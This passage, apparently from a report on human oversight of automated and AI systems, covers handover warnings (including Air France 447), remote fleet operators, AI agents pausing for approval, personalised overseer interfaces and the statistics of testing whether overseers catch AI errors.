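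The designer can avoid some of this conflict by splitting the warning in two. The system first gives a quiet notice that the automated stretch may end soon. This notice requires no action, so a false one does little harm, and the driver can use the time to finish a sentence and put the phone down. The system then demands a takeover only if it still seems likely to reach its limit. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a warning responded about half a second sooner, which gives some support for this design. The demand must still leave the driver the whole time budget, so the notice has to come even earlier. That is feasible for a motorway exit on a map, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

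### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 is an extreme case of an abrupt handover. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the July 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the airspeed readings then became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots had to take over immediately, at night, with unreliable instruments.

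One of the pilots said he had the controls, and he raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots received incomplete and sometimes contradictory cues. The aircraft's computers had identified the inconsistent airspeeds, but no cockpit message clearly stated the problem. The flight directors, which are guidance bars on the pilots' displays, disappeared and returned several times, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was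 the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall.

Two of the seven steps, the warning and the transfer of authority, happened at the same moment, so the pilots had no time to prepare. They also received very little context. The co-pilot's announcement confirmed who was flying, but not what had gone wrong or how the aircraft would now behave. The aircraft had also lost its automatic protection against stalling, so an input that would have been harmless a minute earlier was now dangerous.

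There may have been no good alternative to disconnecting the autopilot, since it depended on the missing airspeeds. But the display could have given the cause and a holding action in one line, such as "Airspeed unreliable: keep pitch and thrust steady". This might have given the crew time to think, because the aircraft had been flying steadily until then and the readings recovered within about a minute. A clearer display might still not have saved them. The BEA also pointed to their lack of training in flying manually at high altitude, an example of the skill problem that Bainbridge described.

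### One person overseeing many vehicles

An operator who supports driverless vehicles from a control room is further from events than a driver or a pilot. Langer and colleagues summarise a working group's discussion at the Dagstuhl seminar of an operator who looks after a fleet in one area without watching it continuously. When a vehicle meets a critical situation, it contacts the operator, who has to stop whatever else they are doing. They can't feel the vehicle move, and they may see only what its cameras show.

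The group left time-critical decisions to the vehicle. The operator mostly makes planning decisions (such as choosing another route), calls for help, or puts the vehicle into a safe state. This division follows from the time available, because a person who first has to find out which vehicle needs help can't prevent a collision three seconds away.

The group thought that before taking over, the operator needs to know the type of vehicle, its location, why it needs help and the possible courses of action. The system could offer those actions as a short list of prepared options. For example, a request might read, "Minibus, Station Road, lorry blocking the lane. Wait, turn back, or pass on the left?" The operator can understand this in a few seconds and then check the camera.

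Prepared options save time but, like the lists of treatments in the sepsis experiment, can steer the person choosing. If a police officer is waving the minibus into a side street, none of the three options is right. The operator needs a way to reject them all and see the full scene, including the weather, the traffic and any messages from passengers.

### When several requests arrive together

The number of vehicles that one person can support depends on how often requests overlap. In an invented example, each vehicle asks for help once every ten hours, at random times, and a request takes four minutes on average. If the operator is busy for a share u of the time, and s is the average time per request, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

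Average wait = s × u / (1 − u)

It assumes that requests arrive independently and vary a good deal in length.

| Vehicles per operator | Requests per hour | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 120 | 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 135 | 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes |

Idle time doesn't show that an operator can handle more vehicles. An operator with 120 vehicles is idle for a fifth of the time, yet adding 15 more than doubles the average wait. Even with 50 vehicles, nearly a third of requests wait more than ten seconds, so the vehicle must be able to stay safe by itself until someone answers.

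Requests are answered faster when operators share them. If two operators share a single queue of requests from 100 vehicles, only 17 percent of requests arrive when both are busy, and the average wait is 30 seconds. If each operator handles 50 vehicles separately, the average wait is two minutes.

The length of the briefing also affects the queue. If a fuller briefing takes the operator with 100 vehicles an extra minute to read, each request takes five minutes and the average wait rises from 8 minutes to 25. If the briefing instead saves enough searching to cut each request to three minutes in total, the average wait falls to three minutes. The designer should therefore measure how long it takes to resolve a request correctly, not how long it takes to read the first screen.

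Requests for help often arrive together because they have the same cause. If a storm stops 20 vehicles at once and the operator spends four minutes on each, the last one waits for over an hour. The software could group these requests so that the operator makes one decision for all the vehicles on a flooded road. It should also rank requests by how soon harm could occur and how serious it would be. A minibus stopped on a level crossing should come before ten waiting in a car park, even if its request arrived last.

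### When an AI agent stops and asks

A person running several AI agents is in a similar position to the fleet operator. The agents stop at unpredictable times, and the user has to leave their own task and recall what each one was doing. The working group's list of context also applies to an agent's request, with some changes. The user needs to know which task the agent is working on, which files or accounts it would affect, why it has stopped, what the options are, when it needs an answer and what will happen if it doesn't get one.

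Unlike a car in motion, an agent can usually stop and wait for the user. If it stops before deleting a folder, the folder remains, and the user can answer later. The designer can therefore often give the user time to read the relevant part of the trace and understand the situation. If an action can't be undone, the agent should not act unless the user answers. Yan's countdown for reversible actions has the opposite default, in which the agent acts if the user doesn't answer.

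An agent that stops at 6 p.m. to ask about a file name may lose a whole night's work waiting for an answer. It could continue with other parts of the task, or ask all its questions together before it starts. But asking early has the same drawback as an early warning, because some questions would have turned out to be unnecessary, and the user knows less about the choice than they will later.

Conditions can also change while the agent waits for approval. If it asks whether to book a flight for $300 and the user agrees two hours later, the price may have risen to $450. The agent should check the price again before it acts, and treat the approval as covering only what the user saw.

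### When there is no safe state

A fallback requires a state in which the system can do little harm while nobody is in control. The Dagstuhl group on driving asked whether such a state exists for a vehicle and whether the operator can always enforce it. A lost connection may prevent a remote stop command from arriving, so the vehicle must be able to stop by itself. The best place to stop depends on the surroundings. UN Regulation 157 lets a car stop in its own lane if it can't change lanes, which may be the least bad choice but leaves the occupants exposed to traffic.

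An aircraft can't stop in the air. An automated insulin pump with a faulty sensor has a similar problem, because too much insulin and too little are both dangerous. Software that handles records may also have no safe point to stop. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, stopping leaves both databases incomplete, and staff may start to work with the wrong one.

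Another working group, which discussed hiring software, found it hard to define a safe state for a system that doesn't work in real time. Pausing the system prevents further unfair scores but delays everyone's application. The same problem arises with the radiologist's tool. If it holds a doubtful scan until she responds, and she is busy with another patient, the delay could harm the person with the bleed. The better fallback is to pass the scan to a second radiologist after a few minutes.

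Where no state is safe, the designer can sometimes create one in advance. The agent could copy the records first and switch databases only when the copy is complete, so that stopping at any earlier point leaves the original intact. This takes storage space and time. Wang and colleagues also found in their study of failed agent runs that returning to a saved state doesn't fix every fault.

The system can also keep doing a reduced version of the job while the person catches up. A drug pump, for example, might deliver a fixed dose that a doctor has approved. If even that isn't possible, someone has to follow events closely enough to take over without a briefing. An organisation that can't provide such a person should use the system only where it can stop.

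### Handing control back

Returning control to the system requires the same steps in reverse. The person has to know whether the system can cope with current conditions, and the system has to account for whatever the person changed. Under UN Regulation 157, a driver must activate the automation deliberately, and it can start only if its self-check succeeds, the road is suitable, and the driver is available and wearing a seat belt. If the car stopped itself because the driver didn't respond to a warning, the driver can't reactivate the automation until they restart the engine. The restart gives them a chance to consider why they missed the warning.

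The transfer must be just as clear when the driver turns the automation off. The car must not switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, because the driver might then rely on help that is only partial. It is allowed to phase out small steering corrections gradually, which could help during the first half-minute, when the driver's control is unsteady.

An AI agent may resume work with outdated information after a person has intervened. If a developer fixes a fault by hand and then tells the agent to continue, the agent may restore the old code because its plan still contains it. The agent should first read the changed files and list what it intends to do, so that the developer can correct any misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Similarly, a remote operator who has guided a self-driving minibus around a lorry should see the vehicle's planned route before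 handing back control.

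## Fitting the interface to the individual overseer

A one-line briefing may be enough for a remote operator who has guided dozens of minibuses around lorries, but too short for one in their first week. A designer can fit an interface to an overseer's role, their skill on each kind of case, their current state (such as tiredness or trust in the system) and their preferences. An employer knows each person's role, but skill and state are harder to measure. People can report their preferences, but they may prefer displays that don't help them catch errors.

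### A view for each role

People in different roles need to answer different questions about the same system.

| Role | Question | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Does anything need me now? | The cause, the time left and the options |
| Domain expert | Is this output right? | The case itself, such as the scan, and evidence about it |
| Developer | Why does the system fail here? | The trace, the inputs and similar failures |
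| Auditor | Does the system treat people properly, and does oversight work? | Error rates by group, random samples and records of overrides |

Each role's view leaves out some information, so people in one role need a way to warn those in another. For example, a safety officer who spots a problem in the monthly figures should be able to display a warning on the radiologist's screen.

A poor layout can also lead people to do the task themselves instead of overseeing the AI. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started to grade every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient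 and frustrating. One said the format of the answers had led them back to their old grading habits.

Judging a case without the AI's answer can be a good way to catch errors, but 15 seconds is too short to do it. Participants later suggested checking only some answers, such as those given no points or full points, and those of students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Others chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students. An overseer who feels this way may catch marks that are too harsh but overlook those that are too generous.

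The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that overseers would not feel obliged to grade them all. This would save time, but the employer would need another record of which answers overseers had checked. The workshops collected experiences and ideas but did not test whether the new designs exposed more errors.

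### How software learns which help suits a person

Two radiologists in the same role may need different help, because one might miss small bleeds while the other mistakes calcium for blood. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues developed Modiste, software that learns such differences during use (*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, 2023).

For each new case, one version of Modiste finds similar cases that the person has already judged and calculates how often they were wrong with each form of help. It chooses a form, the person decides, and it records whether they were right. At first it knows nothing about the person, so it assumes an error rate of 50 percent for every form of help. It also has to keep trying forms it has little data on, or it could abandon a useful one after a few unlucky cases. A common method is to subtract a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate, and choose the form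 with the lowest score:

Score = estimated error rate − exploration bonus

In this invented example for one radiologist and one kind of scan, the bonus is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of cases.

| Form of help | Cases | Errors | Estimated error rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 | 15% | 11 | 4 |
| AI score | 20 | 5 | 25% | 11 | 14 |
| AI score and box | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25 | 0 |

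Four cases are too few to judge by, so the software would show the score and box next, even though the radiologist has done better without help. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a hospital it means giving a patient's radiologist a form of help that currently looks worse than none. A hospital could try out the options on old scans instead.

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 online workers. Thirty of them classified 100 pictures of animals, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the combined opinion of several people. The researchers had made the model reliable for some animals and the human opinions reliable for others. With one version of Modiste, people made significantly fewer errors than with any fixed form of help or with a single policy based on other people's results. However, each condition had only five people, and the comparison used their last ten decisions.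 Much the same policy would probably also have suited everyone, because the researchers had set which help was reliable for which animals. The result is therefore weaker evidence that software can match help to individual people than that it can match help to cases.

The other 50 answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, and saw an early OpenAI language model's answers to some of the questions. Here people did differ in what they knew, and Modiste often withheld the model's answers on mathematics, where the model was weak, from people who were good at the subject. Participants did better with Modiste than with no help, but on average no better than those who always saw the model's answers. Most people gained from seeing the answers on most topics, so there was little left for personalisation to improve.

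### Accuracy now and skill later

Software can also learn from other people's past decisions before a new user starts using it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected decisions from 142 people who chose exercises for fictional clients. On each question, participants got no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that would reveal both. The researchers then calculated which of these four options worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, what the person knew about it, whether the AI was right, and whether the person enjoyed demanding thought (measured by a four-item questionnaire).

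The policy could aim for accuracy now, for learning, or for a mixture of the two:

Reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

λ sets the balance between the current answer, which is all that counts at 0, and what the person learns, which is all that counts at 1. This balance matters for oversight because software that always helps people where they are weak may improve today's decisions but deprive them of the practice they need to judge the AI's answers later.

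In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies that aimed for accuracy consistently led to more correct decisions than other kinds of support. Learning was harder to improve. The policy that aimed for learning taught people significantly more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among those who did not enjoy thinking hard. Those people also rarely pressed the button for help, so designers can't assume that everyone who needs evidence will ask for it.

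The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because the software could identify when the AI was wrong and withhold the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A hospital with software that could identify wrong results wouldn't need a radiologist to find them. The policy also fitted help to broad groups of people rather than to individuals, and even with these groups it had only about 13 past decisions for each combination of situation and type of help.

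### Predicting who will gain from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that it is difficult to target AI help at the staff who will benefit. An employer may therefore not be able to skip all this by giving AI help only to those who seem likely to benefit, such as beginners. In the data, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Error was the distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from reducing one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

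The researchers tried to predict these effects from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The table compares their prediction with a split based on how much each radiologist actually gained, which no employer could know in advance.

| How the researchers split the radiologists | Average gain, lower group | Average gain, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| By actual gain | −0.36 points | 0.47 points |
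| By gain predicted from experience | 0.09 points | 0.07 points |

Radiologists whose experience suggested they would gain more from AI gained slightly less, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Skill without AI was not a reliable predictor of gain either. It appeared to be one when the researchers used the same X-rays to measure both unaided error and gain, because some radiologists with poor unaided results had just been unlucky and would have improved on a second attempt with or without AI. When the researchers used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. A hospital could make the same mistake if it gave the tool to last month's weakest readers and credited the tool with all of their improvement.

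The accuracy of the AI's estimate had a clearer effect. When the estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by about 17 points. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, in realistic conditions, before deciding who should use it.

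Personality tests don't reliably predict who will follow wrong AI advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's tendency to do so was stable throughout the experiment but only weakly related to personality traits, including enjoyment of thinking, the trait Buçinca and colleagues used. It therefore suggests that the software observe how each person uses its help and adjust that help accordingly. The software would have to keep observing, because stability during one experiment doesn't show that the tendency lasts for months.

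### Too few known errors per person

Observing each person takes a lot of data, particularly on AI errors. Suppose a radiologist reviews 120 AI results a day for 240 days, 2 percent of them are wrong, and a second radiologist checks one in 20 (all invented numbers). By the end of the year, the software would have 1,440 checked cases, but only about 29 of them would be AI errors. With five kinds of scan and three forms of help, that is about two errors for each combination. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent would require about 290 errors for each form of help.

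In the other 1,411 cases, the right response was to accept the AI's result, so software optimised for overall accuracy may learn to favour whatever makes the radiologist agree. The designer can reduce this risk by giving missed errors more weight.

Another remedy for scarce data is to start from the group's average and move towards the person's own record as it grows:

Estimate = w × own miss rate + (1 − w) × group miss rate, where w = n / (n + k)

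Here n is the number of known errors the person has faced, and k is larger when people in the group differ less. If k is 50, the group misses 30 percent of errors and a radiologist has missed 5 out of 10, her estimated miss rate is 33 percent, not 50. If she had missed 100 out of 200, it would be 46 percent. Yu and colleagues used a related method to avoid exaggerating the differences between radiologists. For most overseers, the estimate will stay close to the group's for a long time, and a good standard display may work as well for them as a personal one.

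### Adapting to trust and workload

A person's state can change within an hour, so software that adapts to it must measure it often. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

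Trust strongly affected how doctors responded when the AI disagreed with them. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers then changed the display according to the last rating. If trust was 4 or lower, participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, which cut the acceptance of wrong answers at those moments by 10 to 23 percent. A compulsory ten-second pause also helped when trust was high. Both kinds of explanation were less useful when participants saw them on every question, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A false message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not help.

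These comparisons are less reliable than they look. The explanations could change people's trust, so participants who reported high or low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported the same in another. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which few overseers do. The method relied on asking participants to rate their trust, and none of the ways the researchers tried to estimate it from behaviour was accurate enough. A radiologist would not tolerate rating her trust 120 times a day, although she might do it once an hour.

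Showing supporting arguments when trust is low can also make errors harder to catch. If the tool has become less accurate and the radiologist has rightly begun to doubt it, she might decide not to object after reading them. Showing reasons for doubt when trust is high carries less of this risk, though it may lead her to override the tool needlessly in some cases.

There is less evidence on adapting the interface to workload. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a policy could take workload into account, but theirs did not. A designer who wants the display to change with workload faces the same measurement problems as with triggers for adaptive automation. A sensible starting point would be changes that hide no evidence, such as delaying routine messages while the queue is long.

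### What people like and what helps them

What people say they want to see is a poor guide to what will help them find errors, although asking them is much easier. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people's opinions of an AI adviser do not always match how far they rely on it. It cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. The experiments on explanations and cognitive forcing found a similar gap between what people liked and how well they performed.

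Overseers should be free to choose the text size, panel arrangement and keyboard shortcuts, because someone who struggles to read the screen will miss things. But they should not be able to switch off an annoying cue if it is the only independent sign of a serious error. If many overseers want to switch it off, the designer should find out why. The cue may raise too many false alarms or take too long to check.

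### Records on staff and screens that differ

Software that personalises help has to record where each person makes mistakes. A manager could use the same record to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Staff who expect this may protect their record instead of the patient, for example by avoiding difficult cases or agreeing with the AI when an override would count against them. The X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that record-keeping can affect decisions.

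The employer can limit this by letting overseers see and correct their own profiles, giving managers only group figures, and deleting old data. But the safety officer may need to know if one radiologist misses far more bleeds than the others. The employer should therefore decide in advance what would justify opening an individual record, and tell staff. Collecting heart-rate or eye-tracking data would be more intrusive, probably for little benefit.

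Personalisation also means that two people reviewing the same case may see different things. If one radiologist saw a box around a suspect region and a colleague didn't, any disagreement between them may come from the display rather than the scan. The safety officer's chart also becomes harder to interpret, because the override rate could change when the software shows boxes to more people, even if the AI tool and the radiologists stay the same. After a missed bleed, an investigator would need to know exactly what was on the radiologist's screen.

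One solution is to show everyone the same core information, including the images, the AI's result and any serious warnings, and to personalise only the additional help. The software should record which version each person saw and let a colleague open that version.

### Oversight that people can keep doing

Overseers may stop caring about their job even when the interface suits their skills. Faas and colleagues used the 2025 workshops to propose twelve design considerations, based on a theory that good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. For example, an interface could vary the cases, show what each intervention changed and let overseers share unusual cases with colleagues. Some participants wanted the AI to look and talk like a colleague, and one group proposed a penguin that danced in response to good answers. The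 researchers warn that such designs could affect how well people oversee the AI.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried several of these ideas in a real job. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised conversations between students and the assistant and commented on at least five a week. The tutors found this repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

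In week 9, the researchers added features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them choose what to review. Sharing gave them a sense of community, and they had already been passing anonymised conversations around through private channels. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. Although they praised sharing, all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less connected. The researchers suggest that sharing may have made the tutors notice what was still missing, especially contact with students.

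The tutors still doubted whether their interventions mattered. The researchers had revised the assistant only once, so most comments had no visible result. An interface can show overseers that their comments led to changes only if somebody makes those changes. The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The interface could make such contradictions easier to see, but the teaching staff would still have to decide what they wanted from the assistant.

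The study measured the quality of the work, not error detection, so it can't show whether the filter or sharing helped tutors find more of the assistant's mistakes. The ratings are also only suggestive, because the study had eight people and they used the new interface for about three weeks. Tutors liked using the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, which could make detection worse because a dull conversation may contain a serious error. A course could let tutors choose some of their conversations and assign the rest at random.

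Faas and colleagues see a similar conflict in the tutors' wish to learn from the assistant. Learning made the work more rewarding, but an overseer who picks up ideas about good teaching from the system becomes less able to judge it independently. Closer contact with students would also have a drawback, since it would let tutors see more of what individual students had written to the assistant.

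## Testing whether the design helps people find errors

To measure how well overseers catch errors, and not just how they feel about the work, a designer has to give them outputs with known errors, then count the errors they find and the correct outputs they wrongly flag.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the radiologist's hospital wants to replace its AI tool's interface. The team running the test starts by writing down, for each kind of error in the error-and-cue table, what counts as one, who decides and what an overseer should do about it. The team has to settle this before anyone takes part, because people can disagree about the right answer, as they did about the aquarium's ticket prices. For bleeds, two or three specialists could agree on a reading using the patient's later scans. If they can't agree, the team should score that case separately.

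The team then compares four conditions.

| Condition | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | To find out whether the AI helps or misleads radiologists |
| AI alone | To find out whether radiologists improve on the AI |
| Radiologist and AI, old interface | To have a baseline for the redesign |
| Radiologist and AI, new interface | To measure the redesign |

The participants should be the people who will do the job, working at their normal speed. If night-shift radiologists have two minutes for a scan and answer the phone between scans, the test should include the time limit and the phone calls. Participants also need some practice with the new interface, or the test will partly measure how unfamiliar it is.

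The team should assign scans to interfaces at random, so that neither interface gets the easier errors. Half the radiologists should start with the new interface, because order can matter a great deal. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects in their second round than in their first. If they had all switched to a new interface between rounds, the interface would have seemed to nearly double their success.

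For each output, the team records whether the radiologist flagged it, how long they took, how confident they were and what they did next. It calculates d′ and c from the hit and false alarm rates to tell whether radiologists are recognizing errors better or just objecting more readily. It should also name its main measure in advance. If the interface has no effect and the team tests ten unrelated measures, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level.

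### From catching an error to preventing harm

An overseer can catch an error and still not prevent the harm. In an invented example, radiologists flag 60 percent of the bleeds that an AI missed with the old interface and 75 percent with the new one. But the new interface is slower, so they correct only 60 percent of the flagged errors in time, compared with 80 percent before. They now prevent harm from 45 percent of the missed bleeds (0.75 × 0.60), down from 48 percent (0.60 × 0.80).

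The test should therefore continue until the overseer has corrected the output, and the team should compare the time taken with a deadline doctors set beforehand. The team also has to subtract the harm caused by needless interventions, such as sending a healthy patient for more tests. The team can safely use old scans for this because no current patient depends on the result, but it can then only estimate the harm.

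### Measures that can mislead

Data on how people use an interface don't show that people catch errors. Companies can be tempted to use these data as a substitute because they often have them long before they have data on errors.

High agreement with the AI is the most misleading sign that people are finding its errors. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, a radiologist who accepts every result without looking will agree with it every time and be right 98 percent of the time, but catch none of its errors. Frequent disagreement is no better, since someone can reject results at random.

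Clicks show activity, but people can click a lot while looking for errors in the wrong place. The programmers nearly always did some checking beyond the compulsory test but missed most of the silent defects.

Long viewing times are also hard to interpret. Those programmers spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, but that time included fixing it. Physicians who saw a typical chest X-ray for comparison spent longer on wrong advice than those who saw a box, but were not reliably better at resisting it. Very short viewing times are more informative, because a radiologist who closes a scan after one second has probably not examined it.

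User satisfaction is not a reliable measure of whether a design helps people find errors, because users may like being persuaded. This seems to have happened when people saw written arguments for the AI's answers to logic questions. Confidence is no more reliable, since people in the trace study were more confident in their wrong judgements when they used the new interface.

### How many errors the test needs

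Suppose the team wants to tell a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of errors it needs for each interface is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The result is (1.298 + 0.549)² / 0.0225, or about 152 errors per interface. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more errors. Telling 60 percent from 65 percent would take nearly 1,500 per interface.

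If 2 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong, radiologists would have to review about 7,600 outputs with each interface to encounter 152 errors. The team can reduce that number by seeding errors into the outputs. The table assumes five minutes per output.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs per interface | Reviewing time per interface |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,600 | 633 hours |
| 10% | 1,520 | 127 hours |
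| 25% | 608 | 51 hours |
| 50% | 304 | 25 hours |

Without seeding, specialists would also have to re-read all the outputs to find out which ones were wrong.

The figure of 152 is a minimum for two reasons. First, it applies only to the hit rate, which also rises when people become more willing to flag outputs. To show with the same power that d′ has improved, the team must also measure the false alarm rate precisely. If radiologists flag 10 percent of sound outputs with both interfaces, the team needs about 250 errors and 670 sound outputs per interface.

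Second, the formula assumes the error cases are independent, but a careful radiologist will do well on many of them and a tired one will do badly. If each radiologist judges m errors and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, the team has to multiply the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 15 errors each and a correlation of 0.1 (invented figures), the multiplier is 2.4. The team would then need about 365 judgements of errors, or 25 radiologists, for each interface. It could use fewer radiologists if each one used both interfaces, because it could then compare each person's results on the two.

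Showing everyone the same five errors would not solve the problem either. The programmers' success varied widely from one defect to another, so results on a few errors may be a poor guide to the rest. A team that cares about one especially dangerous error should test it separately. Even if overseers catch all 30 examples of it, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

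### What seeding distorts

Airports have long used seeded errors. Bombs, guns and knives rarely turn up in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a dangerous item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it by law. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the technique is meant to improve detection, and that authorities also use the results to identify officers who find too few threats.

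The inserted images sometimes look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample for visual artefacts, because these could make the method less effective. A screener who notices an odd edge around a knife may score well without being better at finding real knives. Seeded AI errors can be unrealistic too. If a tester changes a date in an AI-written letter but leaves the right date in the next paragraph, overseers may catch a contradiction that the AI would not have produced.

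The team can avoid such flaws by reusing the AI's real errors, such as bleeds it missed on old scans. But the team can reuse only errors that somebody discovered, which were probably easier to find than the rest. It should therefore include some that were found only through later outcomes or random re-reading.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. A test with many seeded errors will therefore probably overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary use. It can still compare two interfaces fairly if it overstates that share equally for both. But if the new interface mainly helps people keep searching when they rarely find anything, a test with many seeded errors could hide its benefit.

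One solution is to test in two stages. The team first compares the interfaces in a session with many errors, then adds a few seeded errors to normal work done with the better interface. If ten radiologists each review 120 results a day, including one seeded error, the share of wrong results rises only from 2 to about 2.8 percent. Over 20 working days they would review 200 seeded errors in total, enough to estimate a detection rate of 70 percent with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

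Adding seeded cases to real work requires precautions. The software must reveal each seeded case as soon as the radiologist has decided, keep it out of patients' records and stop adding cases during an emergency. Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are. Before counting a false alarm, someone should re-read the output the overseer flagged, because it may contain a real error that the testers missed.

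The test can change the behaviour it measures. In a study by Becker and colleagues, students found more rare targets when the researchers added known targets and gave feedback. If the hospital seeds errors during the trial and then stops, detection may fall below the rate measured in the trial.

### What large reviews of experiments compare

Before paying for a test, an employer may look for an answer in published research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g of 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g of −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

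| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with AI than without it in both tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task. The wider results follow the same pattern. Combining people and AI worked better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

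The last figure is worrying for oversight, particularly since AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and now outperform people at more tasks. But it doesn't show whether oversight reduces harm, because accuracy counts trivial and fatal errors equally. In a hypothetical example, an AI handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors, of which 5 would each do 100 units of harm and 45 would each do 1 unit. An overseer corrects 4 of the serious errors and 10 of the minor ones, but also overrules 30 sound outputs, doing 1 unit of harm each time.

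| | AI alone | AI with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 50 | 66 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Total harm | 545 units | 165 units |

The overseer makes the results less accurate but prevents 70 percent of the harm. With different numbers, an overseer could raise accuracy while missing the most harmful errors, so the hospital has to measure harm directly.

The experiments also differ from much oversight work, such as looking for drift as a safety officer or waiting for an alarm while driving. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Where the law or safety rules out using the AI alone, a person working unaided may be the fairer comparison.

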